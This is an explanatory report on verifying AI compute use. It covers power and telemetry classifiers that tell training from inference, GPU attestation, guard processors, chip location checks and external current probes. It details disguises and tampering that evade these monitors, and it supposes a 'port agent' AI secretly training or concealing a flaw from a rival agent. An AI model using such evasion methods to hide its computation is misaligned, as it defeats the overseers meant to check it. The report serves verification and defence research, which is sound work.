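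Energy becomes better evidence when the verifier also knows how many tokens the chip has processed, perhaps from records of the answers it sent to users. Suppose the records account for 1,500 tokens a second, but the chip is performing enough arithmetic for 2,000. A quarter of its work is then unexplained, enough to train on about 167 tokens a second. An honest service could leave a similar gap, for example by discarding drafts or running internal tests. The verifier also has to rely on the token records as well as the telemetry.

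The classifier's success also does little to test the energy argument, because its second forest, which separates training from inference, uses no absolute power levels. The results do show that the pattern of power use over time is informative.

Energy readings are more useful for slowing down cheating. An operator that can spend only a tenth of its chips' time on hidden training would need about 87 days for the run that the first section's cluster finished in under nine. This slowdown is the concealment cost k from the previous section. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such overhead makes disguise uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave to future work how much a white-box disguise would reduce performance. A patient operator with a large stock of permitted chips might accept an 87-day run if the model were valuable enough.

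### Nearly nine million false alarms a day

At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a data centre with 100,000 chips, all doing permitted work, would produce about 8.8 million false flags a day, or 88 per chip. This assumes that each chip's readings are divided into separate 30-second windows, which gives 2,880 windows per chip per day. Starting a new window every 15 seconds, as in the experiment, would double the number of false flags.

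Because forbidden training is rare, the flags are even less informative. If one window in every 1,000 contained training, the classifier would almost always flag it, but would also flag about 31 of the other 999, so only about 3 per cent of its flags would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4 per cent of flags were correct, but about 62 per cent of the runs were training.

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more training go undetected. A verifier could also ignore small jobs. Heim and colleagues recommend screening first by scale, since only a few customers use enough hardware to train the most advanced models, and following up uncertain cases with further checks. Screening by scale would help with ordinary customers, but not with a cluster whose permitted work is very large.

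A better remedy is to wait for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm. Let p be the chance of a false flag in one window, and suppose for now that errors in different windows are independent. The chance that at least three of five windows are false flags is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p at 0.0306, the probability of a false alarm in a block of five windows is about 0.00027. The 100,000 chips produce 57.6 million such blocks a day, which gives about 15,800 false alarms. This is a more than 500-fold reduction, but if each alarm took an hour to investigate, the verifier would still need nearly 2,000 inspectors working eight-hour days.

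Waiting longer before raising an alarm appears to solve the problem. If an alarm required at least ten flagged windows out of 20, a span of ten minutes, the whole data centre would raise about one false alarm every two years. The rule would still catch well-disguised training. If each window of a secret run had a 43 per cent chance of being flagged, each ten-minute block would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering the alarm, and an hour would have a 92 per cent chance of triggering at least one.

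The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the extreme case, the 3.06 per cent rate could come entirely from 3.06 per cent of the chips, all running an unusual but permitted job that the classifier always mistakes for training. The verifier would then suspect the same 3,060 chips all day, however many windows it combined.

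Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two windows. When a verifier averages m windows, they reduce the random error only as much as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent windows would. With 20 windows and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9. Adding more windows barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 in this example. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 20 windows to the equivalent of about seven.

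Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a three-out-of-five rule using an external probe rather than readings taken on the chip, and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single GPU. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate, but a similar rate on 100,000 chips would mean roughly 270,000 false alarms a day.

Correlated errors also help the cheat. A disguise that escapes 57 per cent of the time on average might fail every time in some versions and succeed every time in others. The hour of monitoring that would catch 92 per cent of secret runs if errors were independent would then catch only the versions that always fail. To find out whether its errors are correlated, a verifier would need to measure how they cluster in long recordings of real commercial work, labelled by type of job, because an average over a mixed set of short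 runs doesn't show this.

Combining readings from different chips has the same limitation. A verifier could avoid many isolated errors by raising an alarm only when hundreds of connected chips appear to be training at once. But a large inference service may run the same software on all those chips, so a single inference program that resembles training could still trigger the alarm.

### Checking model size, and timing an untrusted chip

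*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses detailed performance counters to check a model's size during inference, without looking at its weights. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests for Nvidia's 4090, 5080 and H100. Some check that a model is at least as large as claimed, which matters to a customer paying a cloud company for a large one. Others check that it is no larger than a stated limit, even if the operator has tried to hide its size. Both kinds set the claimed size 25 per cent above or below the true one and check whether the method detects the violation without rejecting honest claims.

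This would not tell the grid agent whether the port's chips were training, though it might support a rule that allowed inference only with models below a certain size. But according to Rahman and Tajdari, the profiling software behind Wave adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. A verifier could perhaps accept that delay for occasional samples, but not for continuous monitoring.

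A more basic weakness of the nine-counter classifier is that it needs genuine readings. A cloud company checking its tenants can collect the readings itself, because the tenants don't control the host computer. An operator that owns the whole machine could send back false readings unless the hardware protects them. Rahman and Tajdari assume this protection exists and don't claim that their classifier works without it.

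In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume instead that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. They point out that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, so their method ignores the counters. The verifier sends the chip a problem and measures how long a correct answer takes to come back. Each problem contains a fresh random number so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.

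Different puzzles test different parts of the chip. One is a search that thousands of cores can share, and another is a series of steps that they must perform in order. A third uses large matrix multiplications, the operation that dominates AI work. The fourth checks whether data is in the chip's own fast memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. If a puzzle takes one second on an idle chip and the answer arrives after two, something else may be using about half of the chip's capacity.

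The search puzzle has to be repeated because the time it takes to solve depends heavily on luck. Each guess has the same small chance of being right, so the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as its average. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the uncertainty to about 10 per cent. But each extra round uses more electricity and keeps the chip from its permitted work for longer.

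Even perfect timings would show only how busy the chip was, not whether it was training or running inference. A prompt answer to a puzzle shows that the chip had free capacity at that moment, but not what it was doing between puzzles. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use rather than proofs. These measurements are best suited to checking a narrower claim, such as the port agent's assurance that a reserve of accelerators is idle. If answers keep arriving late, the grid agent has grounds to ask why.

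## How hardware attestation makes a chip's report trustworthy

Remote attestation is the usual remedy when an operator could falsify its own chips' readings. The hardware sends a remote verifier a report of which firmware and software it is running, with a cryptographic signature that the operator can't forge. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already produce such reports because companies that rent GPUs want to check that nobody has tampered with them before loading a valuable model. The grid agent would use the same reports to check on the port agent, which controls its own machines and has far more opportunity to tamper with them.

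### How a GPU proves what it is running

Attestation depends on a private key inside the chip. Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture, according to a RAND report that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises. Only the private key can produce the chip's digital signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate links that public key to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results its attestation software returns, including whether the certificate is valid, expired or revoked. A program imitating an H100 would fail this check because it has no certified key, but the check wouldn't expose someone who had extracted the key from a real chip.

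When the GPU starts, secure boot lets the firmware run only if it has a valid signature. Measured boot also records a hash of each piece of code as it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the number. If the port agent patched the firmware to under-report power, the chip would either fail to start or record a hash that differed from the original firmware's.

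The verifier next sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip has to include it in the report. Without the nonce, the port agent could save one good report and send it again every day.

The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, traces the request through the driver to a small processor on the GPU, which supplies the signed measurements. The driver runs on the operator's computer, but it can't change the report without invalidating the signature. It can still withhold the report, so a verifier has to treat a missing report as a failed one.

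Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with approved values. Nvidia generates these values with each build of the driver and the vBIOS (the firmware that starts the card) and distributes them from a central repository. Nvidia also runs a cloud service that can make the comparison and issue a signed verdict. This step catches a genuine chip running unapproved code. The results also include version numbers, so a verifier can refuse an old release with a known flaw even if its measurements match. They also show whether debugging is on, because an operator might use it to interfere with the chip.

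A report describes the chip only at the moment it replies. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for owners and users of data-centre GPUs. If the check came at noon every day, an operator could switch to unapproved software at one o'clock and restore the approved version the next morning. Challenges at random times are harder to dodge. If they arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, a departure from approved software that lasts T hours escapes them all with probability

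e^(−λT).

A six-hour departure would go undetected 78 per cent of the time if challenges averaged one a day, but only about once in 400 attempts if they averaged one an hour.

Nvidia's current list contains 31 detailed results for each GPU, and none of them describes the work the GPU is doing. The closest is an optional entry on the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs, which might help a verifier check how a cluster is connected.

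### Protecting the readings

Nvidia describes attestation as the gatekeeper for confidential computing, in which a chip processes code and data inside a protected environment. In principle, neither the host's operating system nor the machine's owner can read its contents. The GPU's environment depends on a similar one in the computer's main processor (CPU), which establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them. Intel therefore considers checking both more secure than checking the GPU alone.

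Nvidia's *Attestation* explains how a customer uses this arrangement. The customer supplies an encrypted model. Software inside the protected environment collects evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to a verifier, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes.

Confidential computing could make monitoring more acceptable to the port agent, which could prove something about its software without revealing its model. But the encryption blocks inspectors as well as the machine's owner, so a verifier that hasn't checked the software before it starts can't look inside later to see what is happening.

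Genuine firmware doesn't guarantee genuine telemetry either. A power reading starts at a sensor, travels through the chip and the host computer, and ends in a program that judges whether it looks like training. An operator could interfere at any of these points, so monitoring use requires three protections:

- **A tamper-resistant path for readings.** Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can neither switch off the readings nor change their values at the hardware level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that current performance counters are a weak basis for this, because firmware interfaces expose them and their designers meant them for debugging.
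- **An authenticated channel.** The operator must also be unable to feed invented readings to the verifier. A chip could sign each batch of readings with a fresh nonce and a running number. The nonce would stop the port agent from replaying last week's code-scanning during a secret training run, and a gap in the numbering would reveal deleted readings.
- **Verified monitoring software.** Accurate readings are no use if the operator has altered the program that collects or classifies them. Attestation can cover this program too, by adding its hash to the report. If the classifier ran in a protected environment, the operator might also be unable to study it for weaknesses.

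Rahman and Tajdari assume the first two protections are in place. They draw partly on O'Gara and colleagues (2025), who examined hardware mechanisms including workload attestation, a signed statement about the computation itself. If all three protections were in place, the classifier's accuracy in tests on rented and local machines would be more relevant to the case of an operator that owns its data centre.

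Fleet Intelligence has only part of this protection. The GPU signs the measurements of its firmware, while an agent program on the host computer collects power, temperature and utilisation readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia doesn't say that the GPU signs these readings, and it publishes the agent's source code so that customers can inspect it. A hostile operator could therefore try to run an altered copy that sent false readings while the GPU passed every integrity check. This design is reasonable for a maintenance tool because owners have little to gain by faking their own fault reports, but a rival relying on the readings would need stronger protection.

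### Approved code can still do forbidden work

Suppose the port and grid agents agree on a code scanner, and the port agent runs it in a protected environment. The grid agent confirms that the scanner's hash matches. The port agent could still run the scanner on the grid's software without changing the hash, because attestation identifies the program but not the purpose of running it.

The agents could make the rule stricter by having the scanner accept only files whose hashes appear on a list of the port's software. This would rule out scanning code that only the grid uses. But ports and power grids often run the same operating systems and software libraries, so a flaw that the scanner finds in the port's copy may also exist in the grid's. The port agent could patch its copy without disclosing the flaw. The agents would also need to update the list whenever the port changed its software,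 and the grid agent would have to approve each update without learning too much about the port's defences.

A machine-learning library such as PyTorch can run both training and inference, so its hash reveals little about which one a chip is doing. A verifier would need to check the specific program that calls the library and make sure it couldn't load unapproved code. This seems achievable for a fixed inference service, but it would be much more burdensome for a research group that rewrites its programs every day.

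Attestation is also difficult at scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, citing Petrie and colleagues (2025), that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested it would add this in its next generation. Newer chips may already support it. A verifier of a large training run would still have to link thousands of reports to one job and check that no unapproved machine had joined it.

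### A guard processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Their design adds a second processor, called a guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. It monitors the instructions and data passing to and from the chip. Ordinary attestation reports which software has loaded, whereas the guarantee processor could check the work itself against agreed rules and block work that broke them.

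For example, the port and grid agents could agree that the port's accelerators may run inference but may perform only a limited number of training operations. The guarantee processor would count those operations and refuse to continue once the chip reached the limit. According to the description in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a FlexHEG device could also:

- record how much compute a training run used, without counting any of it twice;
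- identify the training data by its hashes;
- check properties of the model, the training techniques and the conditions of deployment;
- support a claim that the chip did not perform certain operations;
- require a time-limited licence, which might need approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so outsiders can examine how it works. They are confident some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Strong physical security could take several years.

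The guarantee processor can also slow the AI chip, because all the chip's traffic with the outside world passes through it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that nobody has yet published an estimate of the slowdown. In large training runs, where chips constantly exchange gradients, even a modest delay could slow training significantly. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than many scattered parts, but a flaw in it could undermine every rule it enforces.

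An alternative design by Petrie spreads security across the AI chip. It would use about 10,000 small blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it when a usage allowance ran out. The blocks would need at most 400 million transistors in total, about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against attacks that read or disrupt the circuitry. It proposes instead adapting existing counters for cooperative domestic companies and developing the enclosed processor for checks between states.

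The same paper grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The most relevant grades, from April 2026, are:

| Mechanism | What it would provide | Grade |
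|---|---|---|
| Attestation built on commercial hardware | Evidence of which firmware and software is running | Near-term |
| Attestation secure against a state that holds the chip | The same evidence from a hostile owner | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation in a protected environment | Evidence about the job, such as its total training compute | Requires R&D |
| On-chip compute metering | A protected count of operations | Requires R&D |
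| FlexHEG | Checks on the work, with power to block it | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic approval by several parties | No training run without every required signature | Speculative |

None of these six mechanisms received the top grade, even though Nvidia already ships the components of the first: keys, secure boot, signed reports and confidential computing. The mechanisms that would reveal the most about how compute is used exist only as designs.

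New hardware also doesn't protect existing chips. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but provides attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Aarne and colleagues, cited in the April 2026 paper, estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Until then, an operator could do its monitored work on new chips and use old ones for anything it wanted to hide.

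### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American legislators have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern to the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed ways to comply, including regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks using signals to the chips.

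Those signals rely on attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark" server at a known location that sends a message to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t puts an upper limit on the distance d between them:

d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance would normally be less than 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply and make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless something nearer the server can answer with the chip's key. Brass and Aarne, whose estimate appears in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thought that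 several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The bill would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It had moved quickly in recent months but was not law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders of both chambers had then agreed to attach it to the final package, which Congress still had to pass.

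On 30 November, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the world stock. It assesses location from telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest reported that when Nvidia first previewed the service, it stressed that joining was optional and that the service contained no hardware tracking technology. An operator considering a new monitoring tool might reasonably worry about what its supplier will require later.

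Confirming that a GPU is where its owner declared it to be does not show what work it is doing or which country the person giving it instructions is in. American policy already treats remote access as a separate problem. Eastland reports that another measure attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese AI companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and that a Commerce Department rule in November was a first step towards such restrictions.

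The Chip Security Act would not let the government disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, one of its House sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law requiring each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such a licence could control who runs a chip and for how long. To also control what the chip is used for, the licence would have to specify the permitted work, and the chip would need a way to recognise that work.

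### When the owner or the maker is the adversary

The port agent's engineers can open its machines, which a customer renting a GPU over the internet can't do. Nvidia designed its existing protections for that customer. The RAND report, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers with physical access have broken trusted hardware that was already in commercial use.

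Perfect resistance may not be necessary, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for checks between states should be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. Attacking chips one at a time is slow, and inspectors can examine a sample. Suppose an operator has doctored 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors choose 300 at random and can always recognise a doctored one, they will find at least one with probability

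1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

They would do worse if the operator could steer them away from the altered chips, or if the attack left no visible trace.

Sampling offers much less protection against the manufacturer. A flaw introduced during design or production could be in every chip, leaving inspectors no clean chip to compare the others with. Nvidia also issues the certificates for its GPUs, publishes the approved firmware values and runs the service that checks a chip's report against them. That might suit an American verifier checking Nvidia chips in China, but a Chinese verifier checking an American data centre would have to trust an American company not to help its own government by certifying false reports.

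Open-source designs and a verification service run by both sides would reduce this dependence. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and a joint service would still rely on keys that the manufacturer put into the chips. If the two states each made their own chips, each would have the same doubts about the other's. The main attraction of sensors outside the chip, such as probes on its power supply, is that the verifier can build and inspect them itself.

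## Telling training from inference with power measured outside the chip

A verifier that distrusts a chip's own sensors can measure the electricity going into the chip instead. A common instrument is the Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the reading reaches the verifier without passing through any of the operator's chips or programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the two sides could vet such devices together, so a Chinese verifier would not have to rely on an American company's keys.

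The port agent can't touch the cable, so it can falsify the current only by changing what its chips do, which usually makes training slower or less effective. Researchers can measure that loss and estimate how often the agent succeeds in hiding the training.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training makes power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle because its steps repeat. In each step the chips run the forward and backward passes at high power, draw less while they exchange gradients, and then apply the optimiser update. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange ends, so in a large run all the chips' power draw rises and falls together. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues describe these swings as a serious engineering problem for runs on tens of thousands of GPUs.

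Chips that serve separate users aren't synchronized, so the swings in their power draw largely cancel. If *N* chips' power draws each swing by *a* watts in step, the total swings by *Na* watts. If they swing independently, the total typically swings by only about *a*√*N* watts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at about 667 watts for each H100, or 66.7 megawatts for a training run on 100,000 of them. Independent swings of the same size would total about 0.2 megawatts.

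The rhythm also appears on much smaller systems. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) recorded a regular square wave in power draw while eight machines trained a 70-billion-parameter model. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that the power fluctuations of a fine-tuning run became more pronounced as the researchers added machines.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range for the rhythm from once a second to once every few tens of seconds, though it is often described as one beat a second. The size of the power swings also varies, and according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters of modern accelerators may drop 80 to 95 per cent of their load within a fraction of a second.

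### A probe on one GPU's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the most detailed kind of external measurement in September 2026. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about ten million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 ordinary recordings covered training and inference on 17 open-weight language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying memory and idling. Another 680 recordings captured training that they had disguised as inference in four ways.

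A single GPU doesn't wait for other chips, so the cluster-wide rhythm is missing and the classifier has to rely on finer detail. The optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect its speed to depend on memory rather than arithmetic, which would explain why the current is quieter than during the passes before and after it.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier is a two-stage random forest like the one Rahman and Tajdari built for telemetry. It uses 30 features, most of which describe how the signal divides among frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been fitted to. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a verifier may be able to use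 a slower instrument.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises by fitting it to three of the four and testing it on the fourth, for each disguise in turn. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. They then added a rule that searches each recording labelled as inference for a single brief dip in power of the kind an optimiser update leaves. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent.

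The 98 per cent is weaker evidence than a result on a disguise they had not seen, because they wrote the rule after learning which disguise escaped. They also chose its threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their existing ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models with reported figures. The run that took the first section's cluster just under nine days would take 12 days with the smallest slowdown and 28 with the largest.

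The 97 per cent figure is limited evidence of how the classifier would perform on a commercial service, because every AI recording came from one card running one job in a loop, and the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not token-by-token generation. In a later study, Kimpson fitted two versions of the classifier to the published recordings and applied them to his own measurements of an H200. The version that had learned from disguised examples labelled all his prompt processing as training. The version fitted only to undisguised work labelled most of the prompt processing correctly but missed one hidden training run completely. His equipment may explain some of these errors, because it sampled more slowly and reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. Even so, a verifier that moved a classifier from a laboratory to a data centre would face differences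 at least as large.

### Following a wandering rhythm from the facility meter

A meter on the cable into a building would be much easier to install and guard than 100,000 probes, but it would lose fine detail. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but the power supplies spread that change over roughly 50 milliseconds at the facility level. This would blur most of what Gargiulo and Kulp measured, though a pattern that repeats once a second would still be visible.

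In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether the rhythm of the power draw alone is enough to tell training from inference, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated a data centre in which one large job uses 90 per cent of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or as the declared inference. For training they used a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which computation fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power then falls by about 30 per cent. That paper does not model inference, so they wrote their own model and deliberately made its power draw noisy.

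Real training doesn't keep perfect time. Chips overheat, network links become congested, and the slowest component holds up all the others. A conventional test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency caught 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm wandered by about a tenth of a beat per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. Their Viterbi line tracker works in five steps:

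1. **Cut up the recording.** Five minutes of readings become 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. **Split each frame by frequency.** The tracker calculates the strength of the signal in 23 narrow bands, from 0.3 to 1.7 beats a second.
3. **Measure the contrast.** The contrast L of a band is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. A general rise in power therefore doesn't count as a rhythm.
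4. **Find the best path.** A path picks one band in each frame. It gains the contrast of every band it passes through and loses a penalty for each step up or down.
5. **Compare the score with a threshold.** Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated inference recordings would exceed it.

With n frames, and k_j for the band that the path occupies in frame j, the score is

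V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ],

where the maximum is over all possible paths and λ, the penalty per step, is 1.

For example, suppose a recording has three frames. In each frame, one band has a contrast of 2, about seven times as strong as the median, and every other band has a contrast of 0. If the strong band moves by one step each time, the path that follows it scores (2 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 1)/3, or 1.33. If the strong band jumps five steps each time, as random noise might, the penalty for following it exceeds the gain, so the best path stays in one band and scores 2/3, or 0.67. The threshold in the simulation was about 0.91, so only the slowly drifting band would raise an alarm. A five-minute recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the tracker finds the best one quickly by keeping only the best route to each band at each frame.

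The tracker detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, even if the rhythm drifted widely. A benchmark given the full average spectra of both simulated workloads did at most 4 percentage points better.

The meter can be fairly ordinary. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An average over a full second takes in a whole beat, high and low together, and so cancels the rhythm that the verifier is looking for. With one-second averages the detection rate fell to 32 per cent, and with one reading a second it fell to 33 per cent. (The minimum of two readings applies to a meter that doesn't filter out fast signals. One with a sharp filter would need about 3.4.)

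Existing instruments often fall just short of this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre whose control system records each electrical device's power once a second. Grid companies' standard telemetry has the same resolution, so a verifier would probably have to install its own meters.

One-second grid readings might still help with a run spread over several sites, which the section on the four premises treated as a way to escape coverage. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compare fast changes in load at several substations and calculate how much of the variation follows one common pattern. For three substations with a correlation of ρ between each pair, that share is (1 + 2ρ)/3, which is 0.33 when the sites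 are unrelated and 0.87 when ρ is 0.8. They designed the method for managing grid reserves rather than for verification, and tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The method also assumes synchronised episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, much longer than the beat that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker follows.

### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues next gave the simulated operator full knowledge of the tracker, its threshold and the meter. They tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 levels of intensity. The tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of recordings at 43 of those levels.

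Only one kind of disguise was effective without reducing speed. Its stronger version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, and its weaker version in 55 per cent. But the model learned less from each token, so it needed more compute. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model under both versions, reaching the same loss as undisguised training took 93 per cent more compute with the stronger version and 267 per cent more with the weaker one.

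The disguise that hid better therefore also slowed training much less, and a verifier should plan around its lower penalty of 93 per cent. At that penalty, the nine-day run would take about 17 days. The penalty fell to 81 per cent when the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the undisguised and disguised runs. These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens, and nobody has measured the penalties on a model thousands of times larger. There could also be a disguise with a smaller penalty that the researchers didn't think of.

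A real run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine many windows. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, the proportion of innocent windows that would score at least as high. They convert it to

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values together as the windows arrive, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one with a p of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Five suspicious windows in a row would be enough for an alarm. However long the verifier watches, an honest facility has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of ever setting it off, provided that its false alarms in different windows are unrelated. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent work, the test raised three false alarms.

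| Disguise | Extra compute for the same loss | Caught within an hour | Caught within six hours | Caught within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version | 267% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Stronger version | 93% | 44% | 75% | 87% |

In the stronger version, 13 per cent of the runs escaped detection, and nearly all of those would have escaped however long the test continued, because some runs resemble inference in every window. If each window had an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, the 288 windows in a day would almost certainly expose a run. Correlated errors also limited the telemetry classifier.

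A detection rate of 87 per cent would deter cheating for the large prize in the earlier table, where the threshold was 81 per cent, but not for a decisive advantage. That rate is also an average over runs that the simulation drew at random. An operator that could predict which of its runs would escape detection would be much less likely to be caught.

### Checking for the declared work instead

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and the line tracker both try to detect training, and an operator can defeat them with training that looks unfamiliar enough. The signature check in Kimpson's November 2026 study instead tests whether the chip is running declared work. The operator first declares every workload it intends to run. The verifier records the chip's current during each one and later flags any activity unlike those recordings. The verifier therefore doesn't have to guess how an operator would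 disguise training, and an operator who cheats has to make training look like one of the declared workloads, not just unlike training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. He fitted the detector, called an isolation forest, only to the declared work, which consisted of idling, processing prompts and generating tokens. An isolation forest repeatedly divides the data at random and counts the divisions needed to separate one window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer divisions and get a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 95 per cent of windows fell below in a second set of recordings of declared work.

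The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of five groups of disguised training, none of which the detector had been fitted to. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which he had hidden 188 usable episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 episodes the alarm was already on at the start, and he counted these as caught after checking that the alarm was normally off between episodes.

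There is less evidence about false alarms. As the section on telemetry mentions, the monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle at the time, as it was for nearly all of those hours. The monitor raised none during token generation, but that lasted less than half an hour. This result is consistent with a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

The monitor's performance depends on the reference recordings. Kimpson varied which declared activities went into the detector and which were used to set its threshold, and tested the monitor on the same day of recordings each time.

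| Activities fitted to the detector | Activities used to set the threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Idling, prompts and generation | Idling and generation | It caught all 188 episodes and gave one false alarm |
| Generation only | Generation only | The alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generation only | Idling and generation | It missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms |

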